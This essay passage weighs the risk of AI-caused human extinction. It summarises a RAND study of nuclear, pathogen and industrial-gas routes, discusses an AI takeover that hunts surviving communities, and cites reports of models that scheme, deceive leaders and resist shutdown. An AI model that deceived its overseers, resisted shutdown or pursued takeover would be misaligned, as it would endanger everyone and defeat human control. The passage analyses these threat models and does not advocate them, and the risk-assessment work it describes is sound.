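Landau-Taylor's history includes about eight popular fears before AI: modern weapons between the wars, nuclear blast, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, scarce resources, pollution and global warming. If we start by giving the end of civilisation an even chance, and count all eight fears as failed predictions, the chance that the ninth comes true is 1 in 10, the same as Ord's estimate for AI. Few people would start as high as an even chance, so the true figure should be lower. But eight failed predictions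 are too few to show that a risk is tiny.

Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025). This failed prediction is a good reason to give his confidence less weight, but the reviewer adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich and asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. Yudkowsky avoids giving dates, and his book's claim is conditional: if anyone builds a superintelligent AI, everyone dies. Years without a disaster before such an AI is built can't refute this claim. Because it is hard to test safely, it needs especially good arguments to support it.

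### The RAND study

Three RAND researchers, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, tried to avoid both kinds of historical argument in their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They examined whether and how an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

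The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's report at length. For nuclear weapons, the RAND team considered three routes: a government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with false messages or sensor data, or it might take control of the weapons through computer networks. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if the warheads exploded over the places with the most material to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

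The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A death rate of 99.99 percent would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, but the team thought a combination of designed pathogens could probably come closer to 100 percent. After the pandemic, an AI would still have to kill the communities that had isolated themselves, while the power stations and data centres it ran on were losing their staff. The team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but did not rule it out.

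The most surprising result was that a few hundred million tonnes of some industrial gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, could leave nowhere on Earth cool enough to live. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The team thought that people could survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving to the poles, but called these gases "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the hypothesis. It was unclear how AI would help to cause such warming, and somebody would have to make and release all that gas without other people stopping them.

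Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people

These four are unlikely to be independent, because a system capable enough to maintain its own power supply would probably also be good at deceiving people. If each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four would therefore probably be higher than the roughly 6 percent it would be if they were independent.

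The team also considered combinations of methods. A pathogen might not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. Still, the team thought none of the three methods could plausibly cause extinction unless someone was deliberately seeking it. Vermeer opposes stopping AI development because people would lose its benefits. He favours safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics.

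The study is strong on nuclear weapons, where its conclusion fits the independent evidence on fallout, soot and food, but it is weaker as a general reassurance. Its hypothesis is easy to defend because it includes the word "conclusively", and very few future dangers are conclusive. Even if three researchers cannot think of a workable plan, a much more intelligent system might still devise one.

### An adversary with time

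The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on AI risk, objected that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the national population. An AI that took control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

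This is a good objection to counting only the deaths from a single attack. It also changes the meaning of RAND's fourth requirement, because an AI in control could keep people alive to run its power stations until it had machines to do the work.

The Nazi occupation of the Netherlands shows how deadly pursuit can be, and some of its limits. The occupiers used the country's detailed population records to find Jews and murdered about three-quarters of them, though they did not try to kill the whole population. Most of the Jews who went into hiding survived. Neighbours risked their lives to help them, and Allied armies ended the occupation after five years. People hiding from an AI that controlled the whole world would have no outside army to free them.

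Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list an agent that hunts down survivors as one way a hazard could reach everyone. Nuclear war and pandemics don't do this. Soot reaches Tasmania only if the wind carries it there, and a virus doesn't seek out an island it has missed. Much of what makes a place a good refuge therefore depends on the hazard not targeting the people there.

| Protection | Against soot or a germ | Against an adversary |
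|---|---|---|
| Distance | Fewer bombs nearby and later infection | A delay, if the adversary can travel |
| Farmland and a mild climate | Food through the worst years | Food, but in a place that is easy to find |
| Closed borders | Keep out infected people | Little help against drones or missiles |
| Waiting | Soot clears and epidemics end | The search can continue and improve |
| Hiding | Makes no difference to soot | Perhaps the best protection left |

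How long the search lasts matters most. Suppose that 100 hidden communities survive a takeover and that each has a 1 percent chance of being discovered every year. After ten years, about 90 would remain. The chance that at least one was left would be 48 percent after 500 years and only about 0.4 percent after 1,000. This leaves out new communities that the survivors might found, but a search that never ends is still a very different threat from a nuclear winter, which people only have to outlast.

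An AI might have no reason to search for survivors, since a few thousand farmers would pose little threat to it. But people have wiped out many species without trying to, by taking over the land they lived on. Yudkowsky similarly expects a superhuman AI to exterminate people while pursuing some other goal. If that is possible, RAND's first requirement is too strict.

### Does such an adversary exist?

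Sceptics can accept everything about refuges and still object that the argument assumes a hostile machine. A machine that hunts people for a thousand years could kill more of them than a virus could, but that doesn't make such a machine likely. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not provide evidence for its central claim.

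This objection is right about where the burden of proof lies. In a paper, the philosopher John Hawthorne and others divide the case for existential risk from AI into two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. People can reject either one. The record of nuclear weapons and pandemics is almost irrelevant to the first premise, and it bears on the second only by showing how hard it is for hazards without aims to kill everyone.

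Tests of AI systems are more relevant, and they have made an AI adversary somewhat easier to imagine. In his 2024 talk, Ord thought the classic scenario did not directly apply to language models because they were not inherently agents with goals. According to the summary of the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), by November 2025 he was describing models that sought goals and sometimes schemed, and he attributed this to a change in how companies trained them.

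Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report for 2026 found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. AI has advanced quickly since that report came out early in the year. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, which are evidence that an AI can act against people's wishes, but much weaker evidence that one could defeat everyone and then keep its own power stations running.
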